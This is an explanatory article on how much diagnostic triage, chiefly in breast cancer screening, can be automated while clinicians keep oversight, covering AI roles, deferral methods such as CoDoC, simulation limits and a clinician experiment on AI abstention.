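# How much diagnostic triage can be handed to AI while clinicians keep oversight

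## What it means for AI to triage diagnostic cases

Triage means sorting cases by risk or urgency to decide who looks at them and how soon. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of this sorting, mostly in radiology. Software computes a score from an X-ray or scan, and the score determines whether the image moves up the queue, goes to one clinician or two, or goes to nobody. Much of the evidence comes from breast cancer screening, where programmes read very large numbers of images and find cancer in very few. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, attribute the pressure to use AI there to rising screening volumes, a shortage of breast radiologists in many regions, and the practice in many European programmes of having two radiologists read every image even though nearly all are normal.

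The largest savings come from cases that clinicians no longer review, but clinicians cannot correct errors in cases they do not see. How much triage a health service can automate depends on how it handles this conflict.

### One mammogram, with and without AI

The NHS in England invites women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years from the age of 50 until their 71st birthday. Under its *Breast screening pathway requirements* (2025), a mammographer takes two images of each breast. Two readers, who may be radiologists or specially trained radiographers, then judge the images independently, which is called double reading. The NHS guidance for readers, *Breast screening* (2024), makes double reading mandatory. The NHS computer system can hide the first reader's opinion from the second, but the paperwork sometimes reveals it.

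If the two readers disagree, the case can go to arbitration, where a further reader or a panel decides. Some services also arbitrate cases that both readers found suspicious, to limit the number of women they call back. Most women receive a normal result, which should arrive within two weeks. Services should offer the others an appointment at an assessment clinic within three weeks of the screen, for an examination, more imaging and sometimes a needle biopsy. A cancer that is found after a normal screen and before the next one is due is called an interval cancer, and radiologists then review the earlier images.

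With AI the visit is the same, but software scores the four images before anyone reads them. One service might send a letter reporting a normal result if the score is low, have one reader check the images if it is middling, and have two check them if it is high. Another could use the same score only to decide which mammograms are read first, starting with the most suspicious. The woman would notice no difference, but in the first service a human might never look at her images.

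### Four roles for the software

In its most limited role, AI reorders the queue of cases waiting to be read. Under US regulations, as reproduced by FindLaw (2025), the software does not remove cases from the queue, and ordinary care remains the default for all of them. The FDA's *Product Classification* entry for such software says that it gives clinicians only a ranking and an alert from its image analysis. An error in this role delays a serious case by leaving it behind less serious ones.

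AI triage also only saves time, and that saving can be lost later in the diagnostic pathway. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly switched AI prioritisation on or off each day in five English hospital trusts and analysed 93,326 chest X-rays. The median time to a radiology report was 34 hours with prioritisation and 47 hours without it. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis did not change significantly. The researchers think this was probably because reports still did not come fast enough, in trusts with limited capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange the next tests.

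AI can also assist radiologists by marking suspicious areas or displaying a score, while they still read every case and make the decision. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies. Two used AI only in this way, and the number of readings did not change in either. Such a system is therefore worthwhile only if it helps radiologists find more cancers or read each case faster. The danger is that a radiologist relies on a wrong mark, or wrongly takes the absence of a mark as reassurance.

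Where a programme uses double reading, AI can replace one of the two readers, so every exam still gets one human reading. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) notes that the United States mostly relies on a single reader, which leaves no second reader to replace. Much depends on how a programme handles disagreements between the human and the software. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025) evaluated designs in which the software counts as the second reader only where it agrees with the first, and a second human reads the rest. Other designs send disagreements to arbitration, which can add work. Sossavi and colleagues report that arbitrations roughly quadrupled in an Australian simulation, though they fell by a fifth in a Swedish study that ran the software in a working service.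 A programme can avoid arbitration by recalling every woman whom either the reader or the software flags, but in a Munich simulation this raised recalls from 13% of women to as many as 25%.

In the fourth role, AI clears part of the caseload alone, meaning that it reports those cases as normal and no clinician reads them. It defers the remaining cases to clinicians, and the deferral rate is the share of all cases that it defers. Some designs also let the software recall the highest-scoring women without a clinician reading the case.

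Services can combine these roles. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, the software assigned each case to one or two readers and showed them its marks on the higher-risk images.

### Accuracy, and who sets the threshold

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it classifies as normal. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease. The recall rate is the share of screened people whom the service calls back for further tests.

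Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, report that Norway's screening programme recalled 3.2% of women in 2024 and found cancer in 0.63% of those screened. About one in five recalled women therefore had cancer, a positive predictive value of roughly 20%. Because so few women have cancer, small changes in specificity matter a great deal. Among 10,000 women screened, about 60 would have cancer, and a fall in specificity of one percentage point would recall about 100 more healthy women.

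Sensitivity is harder to establish because nobody knows at the time of screening which cancers the readers missed. Some of these appear as interval cancers over the following years. Human reading is the usual standard for judging AI, but it misses many cancers. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite double reading. Many studies count only the cancers that screening found, including six of the 13 that Sossavi and colleagues pooled.

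The software gives each case a score, and people choose the operating point, the score threshold at which the AI clears, defers or flags a case. Moving the threshold trades sensitivity against specificity. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) studied one product at four operating points that the vendor had fixed beforehand, and modelled 17 ways of fitting it into a Scottish screening service. They suggest that each site choose among such arrangements based on whether its priority is to find more cancers, recall fewer women or save work.

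The automated share is therefore a setting, not a fixed limit of the technology, and teams in two of the simulations reviewed by Sossavi and colleagues chose it in different ways. A team in Malmö picked a threshold in advance to clear about half of all exams. At that threshold, the software cleared the intended share, and the programme would have found 121 cancers, compared with 127 found by double reading. An American team set its threshold low enough that the software cleared none of the cancers radiologists had found in a separate set of exams. Its software then cleared 19% of exams and missed one of 173 cancers. The products and the type of image differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the two systems.

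### An invented service with 10,000 exams

In a hypothetical example, a service screens 10,000 women, and 60 of the exams show cancer, close to the Norwegian frequency. Reading every exam twice takes 20,000 readings. The service then lets AI clear the lowest-scoring exams and keeps double reading for the rest.

| Setting (invented) | Exams cleared | Cancers among them | Readings left | Cancers per 1,000 exams in the read pile |
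|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 6 |
| Moderate clearing | 6,000 | 3 | 8,000 | about 14 |
| Heavy clearing | 8,000 | 9 | 4,000 | about 26 |

At the moderate setting, 4,000 exams remain, and they hold 57 cancers. At the heavy setting, 2,000 remain, with 51 cancers. The first 6,000 exams cleared contain one cancer in every 2,000, and clearing them saves 12,000 readings. The next 2,000 contain one in every 333, and clearing them saves only 4,000 readings. If the score is any good, cancer will be more common in each further group of exams cleared, so more cancers will go unread for each reading saved as the automated share grows.

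The clearing step has a sensitivity of 95% at the moderate setting and 85% at the heavy one, before counting any cancers that human readers miss. The true loss compared with double reading would be somewhat smaller, because two readers would also have missed some of the cancers the software cleared. Real software may do better than the hypothetical software in this example. Yao and Chae describe a retrospective Norwegian study in which AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of screen-detected cancers.

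Triage also changes the mix of exams left for clinicians to read. Readers in the invented service used to see a cancer about once in 167 exams, but after heavy clearing they see one in 39 because the easy normal images are gone. Hovda and colleagues expect high-risk exams to take longer to read, so removing 60% of the readings may not cut reading time by 60%. De Vries and colleagues point out a related weakness in simulations, including their own, which assume that readers perform just as well after the workload changes.

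The number of readings can also be a misleading measure of workload. The median reading in Norway takes 25 seconds. Hovda and colleagues deliberately allowed a full minute per reading and estimated that all screen reading in the country took 6.5 radiologist-years in 2024, or 9% of the radiologists' working time at the breast centres. Replacing one of the two readers would save about 3.3 of those years. A rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would add about 4.6 years of work in the assessment clinics, more than the time saved.

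### When clinicians can no longer catch the errors

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight as two processes, monitoring and intervention. Someone has to be able to tell that the system has gone wrong, and has to have the authority, skill and means to do something about it. For triage, a simple product expresses much the same dependence:

*share of AI errors caught = chance that a clinician sees the erroneous case × chance that the clinician then corrects it*

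The second factor covers noticing and judging as well as acting, so the line here differs slightly from the one Gaube and colleagues draw. Oversight loss is the point at which clinicians can no longer notice and correct the system's errors in time, and a collapse in either factor is enough to cause it.

Clearing cases lowers the first factor. It is zero for the three cancers among the 6,000 cleared exams, so the product is zero however good the readers are. Suppose a radiologist reads a random tenth of the cleared exams and recognises 80% of the cancers in them (again, invented figures). The product is then 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. The service would do 600 extra readings per 10,000 women and find, on average, one missed cancer for about every 42,000 women screened. Given enough time, a random sample of this size can help a service estimate how often its software misses cancer, but it is unlikely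 to catch an individual woman's missed cancer.

Inattention lowers the second factor, the share of the AI's errors that the clinician corrects on review. If the AI only advises and a radiologist reads every case, the first factor is 1, so a radiologist who corrects 80% of the AI's errors brings the product to 80%. If that rate falls to 40% after months of mostly correct output, half the protection is lost, even though a radiologist still looks at every image. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong. Gaube and colleagues add that people are bad at long stretches of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward accepting the AI's output quickly.

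A service can track the first factor fairly easily by counting the cases its clinicians opened, but the second is harder to track. In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) observe that when clinicians nearly always agree with an AI system, or barely edit its drafts, the system may be accurate or the clinicians may have stopped checking. Disagreement does not always mean the AI is wrong, either. In a study they cite of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital records, human error accounted for nearly half of the discrepancies.

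The two factors may also move in opposite directions. Readers who see one cancer in every 39 exams could well stay more alert than readers who see one in every 167. That would help them find cancers in the exams they read, but not in those the software had already cleared.

### Three forms of oversight

Clinicians can oversee a triage system by reading every case. Poursoltan and colleagues call this arrangement human-in-the-loop, meaning that a person reviews the AI's output and decides whether and how to use it. Clinicians can do this whether the AI reorders the queue, advises a reader or replaces one of two readers. The first factor stays at 1, so the result depends entirely on the second.

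Clinicians can instead read only selected cases, usually chosen by the software's own score or its uncertainty. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (2026), a case study of European law on AI for prostate scans, describes a system that sends uncertain inputs to manual review and must also let users override it and route a case to a radiologist. Selecting cases by uncertainty catches errors that the software's score marks as doubtful. If the software gives a cancer a low score with little uncertainty, clinicians won't read that case unless it is included in a random sample or a staff member notices it.

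The third form of oversight is monitoring the system's overall results. Staff track measures such as the share of cases cleared, the recall rate and the number of interval cancers, and respond by moving the threshold, retraining the software or switching it off. Gaube and colleagues class this as systemic oversight, which acts over days or weeks to prevent future harm. It can protect future patients from a fault, but it usually comes too late for the patient whose case revealed it. The delay is long in screening because a missed cancer may not be found for years.

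Monitoring the software's outputs directly is faster than waiting for confirmed diagnoses. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) tested a running statistical check that raises an alarm when an AI system's scores drift from their usual pattern. Such a check can detect a sudden change, for instance after a hospital replaces a scanner, but not an error that the software has made at the same rate since the first day. Ten participants interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025) were not monitoring their AI, because many of their projects were still in early validation.

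## CoDoC and the testing of deferral on past cases

In 2023, researchers at Google and Google DeepMind published CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which learns from past cases at which scores to accept the AI's decision and at which to defer to a clinician. Clinicians may be more accurate than the software at some scores and less accurate at others, a difference that a service ignores if it clears every case below a single score threshold.

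The published tests of CoDoC used only stored data, and later researchers have tested deferral in much the same way. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, call the CoDoC research "purely theoretical". Newer methods have followed, but *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) still uses CoDoC as an example of a system that divides medical images between AI and clinicians.

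### How CoDoC learns when to defer

CoDoC works as an add-on to a diagnostic AI that the hospital cannot alter for regulatory or commercial reasons. Training it requires three facts about each past case: the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's recorded decision, and the true diagnosis, for instance from a biopsy. CoDoC never needs the image. Dvijotham and Cemgil say a few hundred examples are typically enough.

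*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, a preprint by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), describes the full method. People first set the AI's operating point θ, the score at or above which it flags a case. They also choose a number λ between 0 and 1, which sets how much sensitivity counts relative to specificity. CoDoC then looks for the deferral rule that maximises λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity for the AI and the clinicians together.

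Deferring a case changes the result only if the clinician disagrees with the AI. If the AI would report a normal result, the clinician may catch a disease the AI missed or raise a false alarm. If the AI would flag the case, the clinician may cancel a false alarm or dismiss a real disease. CoDoC compares these gains and losses at each score z using an advantage function, A(z), which follows from the objective above.

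If z is below θ: *A(z) = λ × p(z, clinician flags | disease) − (1 − λ) × p(z, clinician flags | no disease)*

If z is θ or higher: *A(z) = (1 − λ) × p(z, clinician clears | no disease) − λ × p(z, clinician clears | disease)*

The term p(z, clinician flags | disease) describes how often, among past patients with the disease, the AI gave score z and the clinician also flagged the case. The other terms work the same way. CoDoC defers to the clinician when A(z) is above zero and otherwise keeps the AI's decision.

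A hypothetical set of 10,000 past screening exams, 60 of them with cancer, shows the rule at work. Here one clinician read every exam, and the service accepts up to 30 false alarms for each extra cancer found. (That corresponds to a λ of about 0.15, because healthy women outnumber women with cancer by 166 to one.)

| AI score (invented) | AI's decision | Exams | Cancers | Effect of deferring, from the stored readings | Rule |
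|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Normal | 7,000 | 2 | 1 more cancer found, 110 more false alarms | Keep AI |
| Fairly low | Normal | 2,500 | 10 | 7 more cancers found, 90 more false alarms | Defer |
| Fairly high | Flag | 450 | 20 | 3 cancers lost, 350 fewer false alarms | Defer |
| Very high | Flag | 50 | 28 | 4 cancers lost, 10 fewer false alarms | Keep AI |

In the second row, seven more cancers are worth 210 false alarms and deferring adds only 90, so CoDoC would defer. With this rule, the AI and the clinician together find 52 cancers and raise 192 false alarms, while the clinician reads 29.5% of the exams. The clinician alone would find 49 cancers with 292 false alarms, and the AI alone would find 48 with 452.

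Real scores do not fall into four groups. An earlier method searched for the two thresholds between which deferral worked best on past cases, but in a small dataset many pairs of thresholds do equally well, and some fail on new patients. CoDoC smooths the data before it computes A(z), so that the function crosses zero at definite points, which mark the edges of the deferral range. Dvijotham and colleagues found that smoothing helped when they had fewer than about 1,000 past cases and made almost no difference when they had plenty.

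### The result for British mammograms

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months, so the count includes many cancers that the original readers missed. By this count, even double reading has a sensitivity of only 67.6%.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human reads per case |
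|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC with double reading cut false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. The workload figure matches the fall from 2.1 to 0.7 reads per case. The specificities in the preprint imply that false positives fell by less, about a fifth. Recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women.

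The claim about missed cancers rests on a non-inferiority test, which checks that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was five percentage points, or about 21 of the 414 cancers. Measured sensitivity was slightly higher with CoDoC, but CoDoC could have passed the test even with noticeably lower sensitivity than the old method.

With a single reader, the workload almost disappears. The preprint describes this version as more accurate than double reading, but that description is too favorable because this version found fewer cancers as well as raising fewer false alarms.

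At 0.7 reads per case, CoDoC must have deferred roughly a third of the women's cases to human readers, and none would have looked at the mammograms of the other two thirds. The assessment clinic would discover any wrong recalls among those women, but not the cancers that the AI had wrongly cleared.

Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on past cases from an American screening centre whose patients were not in the AI's training data. The AI did worse there than in Britain. After the team trained CoDoC on local cases, the combined system still recalled up to 25% fewer women than the centre's single readers at the same cancer detection rate, with 55% fewer human reads. Some improvement remained when they used only 40 local cases for this training. This is encouraging for hospitals that buy software developed elsewhere, though they would need local cases with known diagnoses before they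 could start using CoDoC.

### Tuberculosis, and two products that deferral could not improve

The second task was to decide from a chest X-ray who should have a laboratory sputum test for tuberculosis. The data covered 23,954 people who attended three centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All of them had an X-ray and the laboratory test. Radiologists and five commercial AI products had read the X-rays independently.

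For three products, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points over the AI alone without significantly reducing sensitivity, and cut false positives by 5–15%. This required one radiologist reading for every three or four patients. CoDoC gave no significant gain for the other two products.

Dvijotham and colleagues checked whether a better deferral rule could have improved on those two AI products. They let CoDoC use up to ten deferral ranges and learn directly from the test cases. This isn't a valid way to measure performance, but it gives an upper limit on what any rule based on the score could achieve. Even then, CoDoC barely outperformed the AI alone. These were the two strongest products, with specificities of 67.9% and 69.1% and sensitivities above 91%, while the radiologists had a specificity of 62.4% and a sensitivity of 89.4%. There was hardly any range of scores in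 which handing the case to a radiologist would have helped.

Deferral improves accuracy only if clinicians are right often enough in the cases where the AI is wrong. A hospital could therefore send a third of its X-rays to radiologists without measurably improving accuracy. The radiologists might still be worth having because they can notice diseases that a tuberculosis product is not designed to detect, but the test did not measure that benefit.

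### How a simulation scores a team that never worked together

To score a deferral rule, researchers go through past cases one at a time. They take the AI's decision for each case it keeps and the stored clinician's decision for each case it defers, then compare both with the true diagnosis. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the standard formula, which in simplified form is:

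*team error = average of (1 − r) × [AI wrong] + r × [clinician wrong]*

Here r is 1 for a deferred case and 0 for any other, and each bracket is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Both halves are needed because, if researchers score only the cases the AI keeps, its error appears to fall with every extra deferral, and the best policy seems to be to defer everything. Konuk and co-authors point this out in a paper for MICCAI, a medical imaging conference. They also found that humans make more errors on the images the AI is uncertain about, so a deferred case is often hard for both.

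The formula is sound, but stored decisions can stand in for live ones only under four assumptions.

One is that clinicians decide as they did before. The British readers judged those mammograms without software flagging doubtful cases, and later experiments have tested whether such flags change what people do. Clinicians' performance also varies without AI. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists in which specificity on mammograms fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. When they simulated a radiologist who tires over the working day, a deferral system that tracked the decline scored 0.837 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, against 0.792 for a system that did not account for it. They exaggerated the decline to make the difference between the methods clearer, so the gain in a real department would probably be smaller. Their system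 also gives the AI more cases as the radiologist tires, which they acknowledge can weaken oversight if the AI is making mistakes.

The simulation also assumes that changing the mix of cases does not affect how people read them, a weakness similar to one De Vries and colleagues noted in their own simulations. If the clinician in the invented example missed three more of the 30 deferred cancers than in the stored readings, the team would find 49 cancers, no more than the clinician alone.

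In the simulation, a review is always available when the software defers because the radiologist's opinion is already stored, but in a hospital the radiologist may be busy or on leave. CoDoC can penalize deferral, which lowers the average number of deferred cases but does not help on an unusually busy day. Other researchers have designed deferral rules that account for reviewers' limited time.

Finally, the simulation places no limit on follow-up appointments, so recalling one woman never delays another patient. This assumption did little harm for the CoDoC setting in the table, which reduced recalls. Another setting raised sensitivity to 71.0% but lowered specificity to 95.1%, recalling about ten more healthy women per 1,000 screened than double reading. The simulation counts the extra cancers as found whether or not the assessment clinics had room for all the women recalled.

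### Rules that look beyond the score

CoDoC is a simple example of a family of methods called learning to defer. The general rule, as Mou and colleagues state it, is to defer a case when the clinician is at least as likely as the AI to be right about it. CoDoC estimates this from the AI's score alone. Other methods also use the image, so in principle they can learn that clinicians do better on a certain kind of image even when the AI's score doesn't reflect it. Some of these methods train the diagnostic AI and the deferral rule together.

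Extra flexibility can make a deferral rule less reliable. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned deferral methods with five that defer when the AI's uncertainty is high. They used 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. The learned methods deferred the right images at low deferral rates, but the performance of one dropped once it was deferring about 15% of images, and that of the other at about 40%. Slight changes in the penalty assigned to deferral produced large changes in the deferral rate, which would make it hard for a clinic to plan its staffing.

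One of the learned methods mostly deferred images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Most of the uncertainty methods did better, although some were also very sensitive to the threshold. On photographs from a camera that was not represented in the training data, no model was accurate enough for a meaningful test of deferral. Wundram and Baumgartner scored only the images that the AI kept, so their results show how well each method identifies its own likely errors but not how accurate a clinician and AI would be together.

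*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026), a study from Oxford, did score the two together, using readings by real radiologists. The readings came from Collab-CXR, a public set of 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. For each of 14 findings, such as a fracture or fluid around the lung, the system chose who should decide whether it was present.

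The radiologists alone were right 91.9% of the time, the AI alone 92.0%, and radiologists who could see the AI's output 92.3%. Classic deferral, which chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist, reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. Sun and colleagues suspect that this method fitted quirks of a small dataset. When they added a third option, deferring to a radiologist who also sees the AI's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases deferred.

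The jump from 92% to 97.5% is large, but there are reasons to be careful with it. The radiologists had not all read the same images, so Sun and colleagues pooled their readings into one composite reader. This composite does not represent any actual radiologist, and it hides the differences between individuals that a deferral system would have to handle. The team also had only 324 images for both training and testing, although it repeated the experiment with 20 random splits.

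A version given only the name of the finding in question, and nothing about the image or the AI's score, matched the best result of 97.5%. It may have learned which reader to trust for each finding, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, without learning to recognise a doubtful X-ray. Such a rule could be useful, but it would defer a given finding on every image or on none. The 38% probably counts findings rather than whole X-rays. If so, a radiologist might still have to open nearly every image, and the saving in work would be much smaller than 62%.

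Sun and colleagues repeated the test on two larger chest X-ray collections, where classic deferral did beat the baselines and guidance again did better. But they had to simulate both the AI and the AI-assisted radiologists by changing correct answers at a rate that depended on the finding. A system that learns which reader is best for each finding will do well on data built that way.

Collab-CXR improves on CoDoC's data in one respect, because its assisted readings come from people who saw the AI's output. But nobody told them that a system had deferred the case.

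### A much smaller saving when every film is still read

The 66% saving for British mammograms contrasts sharply with an estimate based on software in daily use. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (Sanchez, Alford and colleagues, 2023) studied DrAid, a chest X-ray aid at Nam Dinh Hospital in Vietnam. DrAid lists the findings it detects, and a radiologist looks at the film, adds or rejects findings and signs the report. Across 9,775 patients, the radiologist's report differed from DrAid on an average of 6.5% of judgements for each finding.

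Since disagreement was rare, Sanchez and colleagues designed a system to predict it and guide the radiologist's attention. If the system predicted disagreement about an urgent finding, the radiologist would have to answer yes or no before submitting the report. Findings on which it predicted agreement would go into the report automatically, and the radiologist could remove them. Some disagreements over urgent findings would go to a second reader.

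The team estimated that this would reduce the radiologist's burden by 4.8%. The saving was again simulated, and only the disagreement data came from the hospital. The team used reasonable guesses, not measurements, for the effort of each click, search and look at the image. They had not built the disagreement predictor either, and assumed that it would catch 80% of disagreements and raise a false alarm on 3% of the other cases. With false alarms at 10%, the new system would have increased the burden by about 12%.

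The figures of 66% and 4.8% measure different things. CoDoC was compared with double reading, and it saved work by leaving about two thirds of mammograms unread by clinicians. The Vietnamese system was compared with a single AI-assisted reading, and the radiologist would still have looked at every film. The gap therefore doesn't show that CoDoC's estimate was wrong, but it does suggest that rearranging the work saves little when radiologists still read every film.

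Even the low disagreement rate is hard to interpret. The radiologist wrote each report with the AI's findings on the screen, so some of the agreement may reflect automation bias. Sanchez and colleagues had no independent diagnosis to check whether the radiologist or the AI was right. One radiologist had also read more than 99% of the films.

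## How clinicians act when told that the AI has abstained

Simulations such as CoDoC's assume that clinicians decide a deferred case as they would without AI. Two experiments tested this by showing people a message that the AI had abstained. In one, at the University of Michigan, hospital clinicians left more illness untreated after the message than they did without AI. In the other, an earlier experiment on wildlife photographs, the message made people more accurate.

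An AI system abstains when it offers no prediction and leaves the question to a person. The idea appeals to researchers as a remedy for automation bias, because clinicians don't need to recognise a wrong prediction, and can't be misled by it, if they never see it. The Michigan team had already tried showing clinicians an explanation of the model's logic, but the University of Michigan reported that clinicians still failed to catch bad AI advice.

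Abstaining differs from CoDoC's deferral. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) separates systems in which the AI decides some cases alone from systems in which a human decides every case and the software only controls what the human sees. The Michigan experiment tested the second kind, so the AI cleared no cases on its own. But in both kinds, clinicians sometimes learn that the AI is leaving the decision to them, and the experiment measured what they do next.

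### Nine patients, with and without the AI's opinion

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states who care for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. About three quarters were physicians, and the rest were physician assistants and nurse practitioners, whose training is shorter.

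Acute respiratory failure usually comes from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Some patients have two or all three at once, and others have none. The standard treatment is antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. Every case therefore involved three separate questions, and the AI could answer some and abstain on others.

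The team wrote 45 vignettes from the records of patients admitted in 2017. Each included the patient's history, medications, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record, and their averaged judgements determined the correct diagnoses. Participants rated the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100 and then chose treatments.

The AI was a working model that used the X-ray and clinical data. It made 135 predictions, one for each cause in each patient, and 75% were right. Always giving the more common answer would have been right 68% of the time.

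Jabbour and colleagues chose the predictions for abstention by comparing the model's output with the known diagnoses, rather than by building software to detect doubtful predictions. They picked 28 predictions, in 23 patients, of which only about three were correct. Clinicians who saw the AI always saw the other 107 predictions, 91% of which were correct. No hospital could use this rule, because it requires knowing the diagnosis in advance. The researchers used it to study how clinicians respond to abstention separately from whether software can detect its own errors.

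Each clinician worked through nine cases. The first three were chosen at random from all 45 and shown without AI predictions. The team then randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every AI prediction in the remaining six cases, and 134 to see the same AI's predictions with the 28 bad ones withheld. In both groups, three of the six cases came from the 23 patients with bad predictions and three from the other 22, in random order.

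When the AI abstained, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the score. After the three cases without AI and before seeing any predictions, clinicians in this group had to pass a check on the message's meaning, which was that the AI might or might not have predicted the condition and that they should judge for themselves.

### Accuracy recovered, but missed treatments did not

The main analysis covers only the 28 bad predictions and compares how clinicians handled those same questions in each setting.

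| Decisions on the 28 questions | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Diagnoses missed (false negatives) | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diagnoses made wrongly (false positives) | 27% | 43% | 21% |

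The team estimated each row with a separate statistical model, so the accuracy figures do not follow exactly from the error rates. In an appendix, the three diagnostic accuracies are two or three percentage points lower, but their ranking is the same.

Wrong AI predictions lowered clinicians' treatment accuracy by 12 percentage points compared with cases where they had no AI. Withholding those predictions reduced this drop by five points, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Diagnostic accuracy recovered almost completely.

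Withholding the AI's predictions removed nearly all the unneeded treatments that the wrong predictions had caused, but it did not reduce missed treatments. Of every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians omitted 31 when they had no AI, 41 when they saw predictions that were nearly all wrong, and 42 when the AI abstained. The rise from 31 to 42 was statistically significant, but the smaller rise in missed diagnoses was not.

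The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 22–42% for missed treatments without AI and 31–53% with abstention. Everyone also did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or haste later in the survey could explain part of the increase. The comparison between the two AI groups does not have this problem, because participants were randomly assigned to them.

On the 107 mostly correct predictions, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% for clinicians who saw every prediction and 83% for those whose AI sometimes abstained. Overall accuracy, weighted by the size of the two sets, was roughly 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with abstention. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would therefore choose an AI that abstains, and would not notice the extra missed treatments on the questions where it abstained.

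### Why silence might lead to undertreatment

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the AI's abstention to mean that the condition was absent, despite the check on their understanding. The diagnoses fit this explanation fairly well. After an abstention, clinicians missed more real conditions but made fewer false-positive diagnoses, as they would if they had become more reluctant to diagnose a condition. The treatments fit it less well, because clinicians missed more needed treatments but gave unneeded ones as often as they did without AI.

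The predictions that remained on the screen may also have influenced clinicians. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may think more about heart failure because it comes to mind more easily. Or the message may have made the case seem harder and pushed clinicians into slower, more analytic thinking, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. Clinicians rated the cases as only slightly harder after abstentions, at 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 without AI. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

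A clinician would find it hard to work out what an abstention implies about the patient. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) points out that real systems may withhold advice because the model is uncertain, the task is difficult, or the advice is unlikely to help that user. In the Michigan cases, the hidden prediction was nearly always wrong, so a clinician who could guess it should have done the opposite.

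### What a missed treatment can cost

An older study of the same condition shows why the type of error matters. Ray, Birolleau and colleagues (2006), in *Acute respiratory failure in the elderly*, followed 514 patients aged 65 or over who came to a Paris emergency department. Nearly half had more than one cause of respiratory failure. Experts later settled the diagnoses from the complete records and judged that 32% of patients had not received appropriate initial treatment.

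The researchers counted initial treatment as inappropriate if it omitted something the patient needed, such as antibiotics for pneumonia. A patient with two causes needed treatment for both. Among patients whose initial treatment was inappropriate, 25% died in hospital, compared with 11% of the others. After adjustment for signs of severe illness, the odds of death were still 2.8 times as high. The study was observational, so part of this gap may be because the patients who were hardest to diagnose were also in greater danger.

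Unneeded antibiotics, diuretics and steroids can harm patients too. But a hospital that uses abstention to prevent overtreatment needs to know whether abstention also leaves more patients with pneumonia or heart failure untreated.

### Which clinicians changed most

Wrong predictions reduced treatment accuracy most among physician assistants and nurse practitioners, from 66% to 48%, compared with a fall from 62% to 52% among physicians. Withholding the predictions brought accuracy back up to 61% in the first group but only to 54% among physicians. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who usually work under a physician's supervision, may be less confident in their own judgement or more inclined to accept an outside diagnosis.

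After the AI abstained, physicians missed more of the needed treatments despite their longer training. The share they missed rose from 32% to 43%, compared with a rise from 31% to 41% among the physician assistants and nurse practitioners.

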